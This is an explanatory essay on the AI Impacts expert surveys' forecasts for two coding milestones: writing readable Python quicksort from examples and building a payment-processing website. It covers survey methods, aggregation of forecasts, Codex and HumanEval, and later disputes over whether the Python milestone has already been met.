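# Two coding milestones in the AI Impacts surveys: Python code for quicksort and a payment-processing website

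## The Python question and the forecasts of 2016 and 2019

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, machine learning researchers estimate when AI will reach certain abilities. AI Impacts, a research project that studies the likely effects of human-level AI, ran the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its best-known questions concern AI that outperforms people at every task, but it also asks about many narrower tasks, two of which involve programming. One, on the list since 2016, is to write readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. The other, which AI Impacts added in 2023, is to build a website that takes payments. Researchers expected AI to do many of the narrow tasks within about a decade, so people can check those forecasts much sooner than forecasts for 2060.

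### The 2016 survey

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. Their paper *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results, and AI Impacts' web page *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full list of narrow tasks and the unprocessed answers. The team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation didn't mention the survey's subject, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on it.

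The survey covered 32 narrow tasks, ranging from folding laundry to writing a best-seller, and each respondent saw four chosen at random. This kept the survey short but made the sample for each task small. Only 36 people gave a forecast for the Python task.

AI Impacts asked respondents when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. It told them to ignore whether any lab would choose to, so a task can become feasible without anyone ever doing it. A public demonstration only shows the latest date by which the task became feasible. If a lab shows a working system in December, the task was already feasible at some point in the preceding year.

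Each respondent got one of two versions of the question. In the fixed-probabilities framing, people say in how many years the chance that the task will be feasible will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both framings ask for three points on the same probability curve, but people who answered for fixed years tended to give later forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which framing is more accurate, and averaged over both.

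### What the Python task requires

Quicksort sorts a list by splitting it around one of its numbers. If the list is 5, 2, 8, 1, 9, 3 and the chosen number is 5, the smaller numbers (2, 1, 3) go to its left and the larger ones (8, 9) to its right. The 5 is now in its final place. Each side is then split the same way until no part has more than one number, and the whole list is in order. In Python this fits in about ten lines.

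The task is to write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code" for simple algorithms like quicksort. The efficiency requirement rules out programs that sort correctly but slowly. For a million numbers in random order, quicksort needs roughly 25 million comparisons on average, while comparing every number with every other takes about 500 billion. The requirements for concision and readability rule out machine-generated code that works but is long or hard to follow. Quicksort is only an example, so a system that could produce quicksort and nothing else would not obviously pass.

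The question also limits what the system is given to a definition of a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort. The definition specifies only the result, so the system has to learn the method from the examples. They must therefore show the intermediate stages, since before-and-after pairs look the same for every sorting algorithm. To pass, the system has to work out the general procedure from a few runs and write it as code.

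The word "only" is ambiguous. It might limit just the information given to the system during the task, or it might also limit what the system learned from beforehand. Several other tasks in the survey specify training conditions. For example, the image-recognition task lets the system train on labeled images of other objects, and the task about the board game Go caps the number of training games. The Python task specifies no such conditions. The ambiguity mattered little in 2016, but it has mattered considerably since 2021, when language models trained on large amounts of existing code began to write such programs.

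### Writing code that sorts, as opposed to sorting

AI Impacts also specified that the system should write code that sorts a list, and that being able to sort lists is not enough. The distinction mattered in 2016 because it separated two active lines of research, even though computers had sorted lists for decades.

Some researchers were training neural networks to carry out algorithms themselves. A network trained to sort takes in unsorted numbers and outputs sorted ones, and any procedure it uses is in its weights, where nobody can read it. Such networks often did well on short lists like those in their training data but failed on longer ones. A companion task in the survey was to learn to sort lists much larger than any in the training set, without being given the form of the solution. AI Impacts told respondents that the Neural GPU could do the equivalent for addition, and that Neural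 Turing Machines had not managed it for sorting. Neural Programmer-Interpreters had, but they trained on stack traces, which are step-by-step records of a program's run and reveal much of the solution. The examples in the Python task, which show lists partway through quicksort, give a similar hint. Written code avoids the length problem because a correct quicksort handles ten numbers or ten million, and a person can read it and see why.

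Other researchers worked on program synthesis, the automatic generation of programs from a description of what they should do, and were further along with sorting than the survey's wording might suggest. *Program Synthesis from Polymorphic Refinement Types* (Polikarpova, Kuraj and Solar-Lezama, 2015) presented Synquid, a tool that produced five sorting algorithms. One version of the paper is dated 22 April 2016, eleven days before the survey opened.

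A Synquid user writes down the type of the desired function with logical conditions attached, for instance that it returns a list of exactly n items, and supplies a set of ready-made components. Synquid searches through candidate programs piece by piece, rejecting pieces that cannot meet the conditions. If a candidate works only for some inputs, Synquid infers the condition under which it works and adds a branch for the rest. The programs it produces are short and provably correct. It produced insertion sort, a simpler method than quicksort, in 0.06 seconds.

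This involved a lot of help. For insertion sort, the supplied components included a function that inserts a number into an already sorted list, which is most of the algorithm. The specification was written in formal logic and set no speed requirement, and the output was in a small functional language, not Python.

Synthesis from examples was weaker. *DeepCoder*, which appeared in November 2016, after the survey had closed, used a neural network to predict from five input-output examples which parts of the space of possible programs to search. This made existing search methods 10 to 1,000 times faster for many programs. But the paper reported that the method could solve only the simplest problems on programming competition websites.

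Nobody in 2016 had a system that could turn a definition and a few worked examples into good Python. But the test was what a rich lab could do in a year, and a determined lab might have extended something like Synquid to handle at least sorting. It is hard to say whether the result would have handled "simple algorithms" in general.

### How three answers become one date

Each respondent gave three numbers. To combine 36 such triples into a single forecast, the 2016 survey first turned each one into a curve showing the probability that the task is feasible by any given year. It used gamma curves, which start at zero and rise towards 100%. A gamma curve has two parameters, a shape that governs how slowly it starts and a scale that stretches it along the time axis. Least squares fitting picks the shape and scale that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers.

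Imagine a respondent who expects a 10% chance in 3 years, 50% in 10 and 90% in 20. A gamma curve with shape 2 and a scale of 5.5 years fits this person fairly well. For shape 2 and scale s, the probability after t years is

1 − (1 + t/s) · e^(−t/s)

which gives:

| Years from now | Respondent's answer | Curve (shape 2, scale 5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 50% | 54.3% |
| 20 | 90% | 87.8% |

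The match is close but not exact, because a curve with two adjustable numbers generally cannot pass through three points. This curve reaches 50% after 9.2 years, although the respondent said 10. Other people's answers fit much worse. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that the bad fits in the 2023 survey tend to match two of the answers and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, the aggregate hardly changed.

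The next step matters more. The authors averaged all the curves, year by year, and read off the year in which the average reaches 50%. They call that year the "median", and Grace warns on the AI Impacts page that it is not the middle respondent's answer. The two can be far apart. Suppose three people have curves of shape 2 that reach 50% after 2.0, 9.2 and 13.4 years. The middle answer is 9.2. But after only 6.5 years their curves stand at 97%, 33% and 20%, and the average of those is already 50%. One confident optimist has pulled the aggregate forward by almost three years. (Further out it works the other way, and a few pessimists keep the average from getting near 100%.)

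### What researchers expected in 2016

By this method, the forecast for the Python task reaches 50% after 8.2 years, or about August 2024. The forecast for doing the work of a telephone banking operator was the same. Researchers expected the companion task, in which a network learns to sort very long lists, to be achieved sooner, after 6.2 years.

The raw medians, the middle answers with no curves fitted, are later. In the fixed-probabilities framing they were 3 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 20 years for 90%. In the fixed-years framing they were 50% within 10 years, 79% within 20 and 90% within 50. Both groups put the even chance ten years out, in mid-2026, nearly two years after the aggregate date, but they disagreed about when the chance would reach 90%. The aggregate date is probably earlier because of the two effects described above, since the fitted curves cross 50% a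 little early and a minority expected AI to do the task very soon.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the 2016 answers, and its detailed tables show that minority. The August 2024 date is an average of answers that varied widely. Among the 17 people in the fixed-probabilities group, the estimated time to an even chance ranged from 1 year to 25. Among the 19 in the fixed-years group, the estimated chance of success within ten years ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle half of answers between 10% and 80%.

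### The 2019 survey

The reanalysis served as a baseline for a new survey, separate from the AI Impacts series, though Zhang and Dafoe had worked on both. Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML conferences. Most received the questions in September and October 2019. The survey's forecasts came from 296 usable responses, 34 of which included a forecast for the Python task.

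The 2019 survey described the task in almost the same words, but asked when it would be "achieved and made public" rather than when it would be feasible. The new test is easier to verify but harder to meet, since somebody has to do the task and announce it. As the authors point out, if the 2019 forecast is earlier than the 2016 one, researchers must have become more optimistic, but a later forecast could just reflect the stricter test.

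The fixed years changed as well, from 10, 20 and 50 to 1, 5 and 10. And the authors preferred a new way of combining the curves. Instead of averaging probabilities, they took the median of everyone's shape numbers and, separately, the median of everyone's scale numbers, and drew a single curve from those two medians. They cite evidence that this gives more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. To their credit they also published the results under the old method, for both surveys:

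| Python task | 2016 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 36 | 34 |
| Raw median, years to a 10% / 50% / 90% chance | 3 / 10 / 20 | 5 / 10 / 15 |
| Raw median, chance within 10 years | 50% | 70% |
| 50% year, averaging probabilities | 2024.7 | 2027.6 |
| 50% year, median shape and scale | 2031.4 | 2028.3 |

In the last two rows, the forecast moved about three years later between the surveys under the old method, but about three years earlier under the new one. Most of the disagreement comes from the 2016 column, where the same 36 sets of answers give either late 2024 or the first half of 2031, depending on the method. A median shape and a median scale can come from two different respondents, and the curve they produce together need not resemble anyone's opinion.

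The raw answers do not settle it either. People in the fixed-probabilities framing put the 50% chance ten years away in both surveys, which moved the date from 2026 to 2029, but there were only 11 of them in 2019. The fixed-years group seems to have become more optimistic. Its 2019 answers gave a 70% chance by late 2029, compared with roughly 60% on a straight line between the 2016 answers for 10 and 20 years. But ten years was the shortest period offered in 2016 and the longest in 2019, and that alone could have raised the 2019 figure.

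Zhang and colleagues tested whether the two aggregate curves for the Python task differ by more than chance would produce. Two different measures of distance gave p-values of 0.47 and 0.59, both far from significant. With samples this small, the tests could easily have missed a real shift of a few years in either direction.

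## Language models write the code in 2021 and 2022, and a dispute over whether that counts

In autumn 2019, respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey who were given the fixed-years framing put the median chance of success on the Python task at 8% within one year and 40% within five. Less than two years later, OpenAI published a language model that wrote short Python functions from descriptions in English. By the end of 2022, anyone with a web browser could get a language model to write quicksort. People still dispute whether such a model does the task as AI Impacts worded it, since it was trained on a great deal of other people's code.

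### Codex and HumanEval

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built the model, called Codex. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and Codex learned to do this for Python files. OpenAI collected the files in May 2020 from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. After removing files that looked machine-generated or malformed, OpenAI had 159 gigabytes left. The largest version of Codex had 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

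To test Codex, the team wrote 164 programming problems by hand and called the set HumanEval. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a function and a short description, often with an example or two, and writes the rest. The testers then run the code against an average of 7.7 checks per problem. The problems vary widely in difficulty. Codex succeeded in 90% of attempts at adding one to every number in a list, but in only 0.5% of attempts at undoing a simple scrambling of letters.

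On a single attempt Codex solved 28.8% of the problems, against 0% for GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of the year before. With 100 attempts per problem it solved 70.2%. The second figure flatters the model, because a problem counts as solved if any one of the 100 attempts passes. Chen and colleagues estimate it from 200 attempts. If c of those are correct, the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one correct program is

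1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose only two of the 200 are correct. The model then scores 1% on that problem with one attempt and 75% with 100. In ordinary use nobody has the checks to hand, and someone has to settle on one answer. A version of Codex with extra training on self-contained functions solved 77.5% of the problems with 100 attempts, but only 44.5% when the team kept just the attempt that the model rated most probable.

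Codex was still weak at programming. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory course to solve more of the problems than Codex did. When they combined simple text operations in one description, each extra operation cut its success rate by a factor of two or three.

HumanEval also checks only whether code works, while the survey required code that is concise, efficient and readable. GitHub opened its programming assistant Copilot, which runs on a descendant of Codex, to testers in June 2021. *Is GitHub Copilot a blessing, or a curse?* (2021), an early review on the site fast.ai, found that its code was badly organized and ignored ready-made solutions, even ones in Python's standard library. These faults probably matter less for quicksort than for most programs, because the web has many good versions to imitate.

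Models improved quickly after that. In February 2022 DeepMind announced AlphaCode, which placed around the middle of the field in simulated programming competitions, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By 2024 the best models solved over 90% of HumanEval on the first attempt, so the test was no longer useful for comparing them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a top score of 80.9% at the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a harder test in which models fix real reported bugs in Python projects. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AIs will succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a person years, if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas.

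### What a passing answer looks like

Suppose the specification defines a list as sorted if no number in it is larger than the next one. The system then receives several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort. In the example below, the first number of each part is the pivot, which divides that part in two.

| Step | Part | Pivot | Smaller | Equal or larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 7, 1, 4, 2 | 4 | 1, 2 | 7, 4 |
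| 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | none | 2 |
| 3 | 7, 4 | 7 | 4 | none |
| Result | 1, 2, 4, 4, 7 | | | |

From this and a few similar runs, the system should produce something like:

```python
def quicksort(items):
    """Return the items in ascending order."""
    if len(items) <= 1:
        return items
    pivot, *rest = items
    smaller = [x for x in rest if x < pivot]
    others = [x for x in rest if x >= pivot]
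    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(others)
```

The example includes a second 4 because a system that had been shown only lists without repeats might write "larger than" where this code has "equal or larger", and its program would then drop the second 4 without raising an error. The output would still meet the specification, since 1, 2, 4, 7 is also a sorted list.

Whether this answer is "efficient" is debatable. It does well on numbers in random order. If the list is already in order, though, the first number is always the smallest, so each split removes only one number and the work grows with the square of the length. At around a thousand numbers Python stops with an error, because by default it allows only about that many function calls inside one another. Picking the pivot at random fixes the problem, but a system that copied the examples faithfully would inherit it.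 (The shortest good answer is to call Python's built-in sorting function, which obviously evades the exercise.)

### How early Codex was

OpenAI released the Codex paper on 7 July 2021, about five years after the first survey, three years before the aggregate forecast date of August 2024 and five years before the raw median date of mid-2026.

The respondents had allowed for an arrival this early, even though it looks like a bad miss. The imagined respondent whose curve has shape 2 and a scale of 5.5 years gave the same three answers as the raw medians in the fixed-probabilities framing. That curve gives about a 24% chance of arrival by July 2021, so a single early arrival does not refute the forecast.

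The date is earlier still under the survey's definition of "feasible", which only required a lab to be within a year of success. OpenAI had its training files by May 2020, and its early tests had already shown that GPT-3 could write simple programs from descriptions without special training for code. A lab that started in mid-2020 could probably have finished within a year, and perhaps one that started earlier could have too. The same curve is at about 17% after four years.

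The 2019 respondents were further off. A straight line between their 8% chance within one year and 40% within five gives about 14% by July 2021. Zhang and colleagues asked when the task would be achieved and made public, so the July 2021 date does not need to be backdated.

Amateur forecasters did no better. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, opened the question *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016) on 31 December 2016 and stopped taking forecasts in January 2020. The 171 participants' median was 16 November 2026, within months of the survey's raw median, and they gave only a 25% chance of a date before 27 March 2023. Metaculus resolved the question as of 7 July 2021, the day the Codex paper came out. The question differs from the Python task, so the agreement between the medians is only suggestive, but both groups seem to have expected this kind of program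 about five years later than it arrived.

It would be a mistake to generalize from that. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Charles Dillon saw weak evidence overall that Metaculus users expected more progress than actually occurred. Six of the seven AI date questions that had resolved by then resolved early, but there were 41 such questions, mostly about distant events, and the first ones to resolve are bound to be mostly the early ones. Of the five that forecasters had thought at least 75% likely to have resolved already, only two had.

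### The dispute over "given only"

In March 2023, Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, graded the 2016 survey's narrow tasks and counted the Python task as met. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts disagreed, arguing that language models don't count for the sorting tasks at all, because the question says the system is "given only" a specification and some examples, and Codex had also been given a large part of GitHub.

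The case for this reading, under which a model may not learn quicksort from other people's programs, is stronger than it may look today. If a model may learn from them, a user can just type "write quicksort", and the specification and examples are unnecessary. AI Impacts included them, which suggests that it wanted a system to infer a procedure from a few sample runs. Much of the field was attempting this in 2016, including *DeepCoder*, which started from input-output examples. Prior exposure was also a concern with Codex. Chen and colleagues wrote their test problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many existing ones. They also found, to their surprise, that starting from a trained language model sped up training but did not make Codex better at coding than starting from scratch, so its ability to program came mostly from the code it was trained on.

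Levermore defended the prompt reading by arguing that "given" describes what the system gets when it is set the goal, after training. If AI Impacts had meant to restrict training, he thought, it should have written "trained only on". He compared the task with another on the same list, beating the best human players of the video game Starcraft 2 "given a video of the screen". That phrase means that the system sees what a human player sees during a game, not that it may never have learned from anything except video. The survey's image-recognition and Go tasks also support this reading, because they state their training conditions explicitly. Levermore said, however, that he could be persuaded otherwise.

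The training reading has a further problem. A definition of a sorted list and some lists of numbers contain no Python, so a system that had learned from nothing else could not know how to write a loop. Any reading must therefore allow some training on code. Under the training reading, some code must still be excluded, presumably sorting programs, but AI Impacts did not specify which code was allowed.

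The prompt reading better matches the sentence's wording, though the training reading better fits its apparent purpose. Nobody knows which reading the 36 respondents had in mind. Some may have been forecasting a harder task than others, which is one more reason not to rely on the exact year of the forecast.

### Models that have not read the code

If the training reading is right, there is only indirect evidence on whether any system has passed. *DeepCoder* and its successors handled only small problems. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, a Google paper from August 2021, tested models with up to 137 billion parameters on 974 Python problems suitable for beginners. The largest model solved 59.6% of them after seeing a few worked examples. It had no extra training on code, but the web text it was trained on still included some, in programming tutorials and in forums where people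 post their solutions. Quicksort is a popular subject in both.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ran the cleanest test so far. In *Introducing talkie*, they describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, when there were no programming languages. They gave models of this kind HumanEval problems, with a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt to learn from, and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. They ran the same test on models of identical design trained on the modern web.

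The old-text models did far worse, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues suggest this shows some grasp of inverse functions. Quicksort is much harder, because the model would have to write a function that calls itself on two smaller lists.

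This result is evidence against the idea that a model of this size can learn programming from the prompt alone. It is weaker evidence about the training reading, which doesn't require ignorance of computers. The old-text models also had worse material to learn from. In controlled experiments, a model trained on conventionally scanned text from old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and cleaning up the scanned text raised that to 70%.

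A system can also find sorting code without reading any. In 2023 DeepMind announced AlphaDev, which learned by trial and error to build sorting routines one machine instruction at a time, rewarded for correctness and speed. Some of its routines for sorting three to five numbers outperformed existing human-written ones and were added to a standard C++ library. They would fail the survey's test because they are low-level machine instructions, handle only very short lists and are not meant for people to read.

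To come closest to settling the matter, researchers could train a strong model on ordinary data with all sorting programs and descriptions of them removed, then show it the examples. The filtering would be laborious because sorting appears in so much code. If Redwood Research is roughly right about what current models can do, such a model would probably succeed, and a leading lab could probably run the experiment within a year. In that case, the task is feasible by now under the training reading too, though several years later than under the prompt reading.

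### Levermore's score for all 32 tasks

Levermore graded the Python task along with the survey's 31 other narrow tasks, using the median answers from the fixed-probabilities framing. He compared what AI had publicly done by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, with what respondents had expected to be feasible after five and a half years. He allowed the extra year because a lab may take up to that long to complete a feasible task. He judged that AI had completed 10 of the tasks, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that respondents had expected about 9.

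He also calculated a Brier score, which measures how far forecasts were from the outcomes. It is the average, over all tasks, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner.

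The Python task shows how rough this scoring is. Five and a half years falls between the median forecasts for a 10% and a 50% chance of meeting the task. Levermore rounded down to 10%, although a smooth curve gives about 26%. He counted the task as met, so it contributes (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, close to the worst possible score. If Stein-Perlman is right that it was not met, it contributes 0.01, and the overall score improves from 0.21 to 0.19. An earlier version of the analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, also reported 0.19, before Levermore changed his mind about two other tasks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which tried to date the same milestones, calls the exercise "hard and subjective".

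Levermore concluded that the researchers were fairly accurate and had some idea of which areas would advance fastest. To support the second claim, he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random and got a much worse score of 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and a uniform forecast is a tougher comparison. Giving every task the same 28% chance (9 out of 32) would have scored about 0.216, very close to the researchers' score, partly because rounding removed some of the information in their forecasts. The result is much better evidence that they judged the overall pace well than that they knew which tasks would come first. According to Levermore, AI had moved faster than they expected in coding and text generation, and slower in robotics and game playing.

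## What researchers forecast for both tasks in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts asked researchers about the Python task again in summer 2022, a year after the Codex paper, and in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. Both times, the aggregate forecast still placed the task in the future. The 2023 survey was the first to include the payment website task, and respondents gave it at least an even chance of being feasible by 2028.

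### The Python task, asked again

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 authors from the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and received 738 responses between 12 June and 3 August 2022. In 2023 it added four publication venues, offered each participant $50, and received 2,778 responses between 5 and 24 October. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on both surveys. Respondents again saw four tasks each, which gave around 250 estimates per task in 2023. The 2022 figure was probably nearer 90, since 738 people each answering four questions from a list of 32 would give roughly that many estimates per task.

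Grace and colleagues give the aggregate forecast for the Python task only as a dot on a chart. The dates that people quote, around 2027 from the 2022 survey and 2025 from the 2023 survey, are rounded readings of the chart from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review that Benjamin Todd wrote for the careers organization 80,000 Hours in March 2025. In the 2023 results, the dot is slightly before the middle of 2025, and the bar around it runs from soon after the survey (a 25% chance) to a little after 2028 (a 75% chance). Respondents expected AI to do the Python task earlier than any of the other 38 tasks.

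In the 2016 survey, the aggregate forecast for the Python task was August 2024. Between 2016 and 2022, the period in which OpenAI built and published Codex, the forecast moved more than two years later. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later.

The raw medians moved the other way, from 2026 in the 2016 survey, a wait of ten years for the Python task, to 2025 in the 2022 survey, a wait of three. The 2022 figure is from Scott Alexander's essay for Asterisk, which graded the surveys' milestones. As with the 2019 survey, whether researchers seem to have become more or less optimistic depends on how their answers are combined. The 2022 aggregate is probably later than the raw median because it includes the later answers of the fixed-years group and gives weight to people who expected a very long wait.

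### Did the forecast change between 2022 and 2023?

Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test to check this for people given the fixed-probabilities framing. The test compares two averages after removing the highest and lowest answers in each group. Trimming makes sense here because the team recorded "never" as 100 million years in the 2023 data, and one such answer would dominate an ordinary average.

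The average forecast wait for an even chance was 2.52 years shorter in 2023. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 years longer to 5.69 years shorter. The p-value is 0.077, meaning that if the expected wait had not changed, samples like these would differ by at least this much about 8% of the time. This is suggestive but does not meet the usual 5% threshold.

Part of the 2.52-year decrease comes from the time between the surveys. Respondents gave the number of years from the survey, and the surveys were fourteen months apart, so a group that kept the same calendar date would have given an answer about 1.2 years shorter. Subtracting that leaves an expected date about 1.3 years earlier, with an interval from roughly 1.8 years later to 4.5 years earlier. The evidence that researchers revised their date for this task is therefore weaker than the p-value suggests.

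The test did not include the other half of the respondents, who answered in the fixed-years framing, so it does not test the move from 2027 to 2025 on the chart. But the Python result fits a wider pattern. Seven of the 32 repeated tasks passed the 5% threshold, all with shorter waits, while chance alone would produce one or two. The new venues probably do not explain the change either, because in 2023 the forecasts of authors from the two original conferences and from the four new venues differed by only about 0.4 years on the Python task.

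### Why the task was still in the future

If the task is read as writing the code from a prompt, Codex had done it by July 2021. There are several possible reasons why researchers still gave later dates.

The question was included because Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it. Its inclusion may have misled people, since they might assume that AI had not yet achieved a task listed as a future milestone. But respondents could answer zero years, and Alexander notes that a few did so for milestones that had already been reached.

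The gamma curves also start at zero on the day of the survey, so they cannot represent a task that has already been done, and the published year can never fall before the survey. On its own, this distortion is small. If everyone had answered zero, the forecast would have been 2022 or 2023, so the curve's starting point cannot explain a forecast of two or five years.

It can hide a disagreement, though. Suppose that 35% of the 2022 respondents had thought the task already feasible, and that all the others had the same curve as the imagined respondent from 2016. After five years that curve stands at 23%, so the average is

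0.35 + 0.65 × 0.23 ≈ 0.50

and the published forecast is 2027, with a third of the respondents saying "now". The real answers were not like this, as far as Alexander's account goes, but the published year could not have revealed it if they had been.

The fixed-years framing probably matters more. Its shortest period is ten years, so people who expect success within months and people who expect it in five years may both answer 95%. A gamma curve of shape 2 that reaches 95% after ten years reaches 50% after about three and a half years. With an answer of 99%, it still takes two and a half years to reach 50%. Half the respondents therefore could hardly indicate that the task was imminent without answering 100%. This could account for much of the 2023 forecast, which was less than two years out. It cannot account for the three-year raw median in 2022, which seems to come from the other framing.

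Some respondents may have taken the training reading, on which Codex fails. Stein-Perlman, who defended that reading, co-authored the 2023 survey. But most respondents were probably picturing something easy. Learning to write quicksort without ever having seen a sorting program sounds harder than writing a good high-school history essay, yet respondents in 2023 put the Python task first and the essay second. The companion task of learning to sort very long lists, in which the system is explicitly not told the form of the solution, came 23rd.

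Respondents in 2022 may also have wanted more reliability than Codex had. Its success rate on first attempts was low, so they could reasonably have decided that it was not yet good enough for "simple algorithms" in general.

The remaining explanation is that some researchers did not know what recent systems could do. Someone who works on robotics or learning theory might well have missed a year-old paper about code. This is plausible for 2022 but much less so for October 2023, when anyone could have asked ChatGPT to write quicksort.

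Respondents may have answered hastily in both years. In 2022, AI Impacts told people that the survey would take around 15 minutes and asked them to "just give us your current best guesses". In 2023, the team discarded answers from 206 participants who said a milestone was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible.

### Alexander's criticism of the 2022 answers

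Alexander takes the ignorance explanation furthest. By his grading, AI had already met three of the milestones when the 2022 survey opened. Respondents predicted 2025 for two of them, the Python task and the grouping of unfamiliar images, and 2027 for the third, playing poker well enough to win the World Series. But a program called Pluribus had beaten top poker professionals in 2019, the year the 2016 respondents had predicted. He concludes that the survey sometimes "fails to notice when things have already happened".

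Alexander also reports that nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none came later. None could have come late yet, because the earliest date on their list was 2024 and he was writing in 2023. His figure for the confidence intervals is stronger evidence against the forecasts. Eight of the nine milestones arrived at a time when respondents had given them less than a 10% chance. With 32 tasks, well-calibrated forecasters should see about three such surprises at most.

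Alexander considers the reply that asking about milestones already reached is a trick question, which might make respondents doubt that they have understood it. To check this, he looks at five milestones that he credits to ChatGPT, which came out a few months after the survey closed. Nobody had publicly achieved these when people answered, yet respondents still predicted that they would take four to ten years. This weakens the reply, but failing to foresee ChatGPT would not show that researchers were out of touch with their own field, as not knowing about Codex would.

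Alexander's suspicion that people pick a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, and would give the same number whenever they were asked, seems too strong for the Python task. The median date across all 32 tasks did move three years later between 2016 and 2022, but the Python task was one of only five whose date moved earlier. Respondents in 2022 said it would take three years, whereas repeating the earlier answer of ten would have put the date at 2032. They evidently knew that AI was close to being able to write such code, but misjudged whether it already could.

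Sources disagree about how far off the researchers were because they date the achievement differently. Alexander dates it to 2021. 80,000 Hours cites the same forecasts as a sign that researchers were too pessimistic, but says only that AI could "maybe" do the task in 2023 and definitely could by 2024. By those dates, the 2023 forecast was a year or two too late.

### The payment website task

The seven tasks new in 2023 were building the payment website, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, wiring a new house, fine-tuning an existing language model, finding and patching a security flaw in widely used software, replicating a machine learning paper, and carrying out a study good enough for a leading conference. In all seven, the system must finish without further human input. Each is a whole project, whereas most of the older tasks involve a single output, such as a translation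 or a song. The new software tasks match the work of what people now call a coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little or no help.

In the payment website task, the system receives a set of specifications and has to build, from scratch, a website that can handle payments. The site must have three parts:

- a frontend, meaning the pages that a customer sees and clicks on
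- a backend, meaning the programs and database on the server that keep track of things like orders
- secure payment integration, meaning a safe connection to a service that charges the customer's card.

The question leaves open how long or detailed the specifications are, though a "set of specifications" is more than the one-sentence description that the system gets for wiring a house or fine-tuning a model. "From scratch" presumably rules out filling in a ready-made shop template, but it can hardly rule out all existing software, since human developers don't write their own databases. The question doesn't require the site to open for business or take real money.

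The website task also has no standard for passing. AI Impacts asked only that the payment integration be "secure", without saying who should check this or how. By contrast, a fine-tuned model has to improve on a benchmark chosen in advance, and a replication has to meet the rules of an established reproducibility challenge.

According to Grace and colleagues, the aggregate forecast gives the payment-processing website at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. As with the Python task, they show the exact year and the range from 25% to 75% only on a chart. The website is 14th of the 39 tasks on the chart, just after beating the best players of Starcraft 2 and just before doing the work of a telephone banking operator. Respondents expected it well before patching a security flaw, which came 33rd. Given the survey's definition of "feasible", a forecast of 2028 is compatible with a first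 working site in 2029.

The payment-processing website task has only one round of answers, so its forecasts can't be compared over time as those for the Python task can. The journal version of the paper, published in October 2025, describes no survey after 2023. AI Impacts plans to run more surveys and, according to Adamczewski, intends to use his code to analyze them.

The summary of the result suggests a harder task than the one respondents saw. The abstract of the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), which has the same title as the journal article, lists "autonomously constructing a payment processing site from scratch". A payment processor is ordinarily a company like Stripe or PayPal, which moves money between customers, banks and shops, and building one would mean dealing with card networks, fraud and financial regulation. The task in the survey was much smaller, and a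 site that sells T-shirts and passes card details to Stripe over a secure connection would meet it. The abstract also leaves out the specifications, so a reader might think the system has to decide what to build.

The preprint's abstract also mistakenly gives a 50% chance of AI systems "achieving" the milestones by 2028, whereas respondents were estimating when the milestones would be feasible. The journal version corrects this but keeps the phrase "payment processing site". That short description has spread beyond the paper. Adamczewski looked through 20 works that cite the preprint and found a white paper from the IEEE's standards body that reported only two of the survey's results, the payment processing site and the fine-tuned language model.

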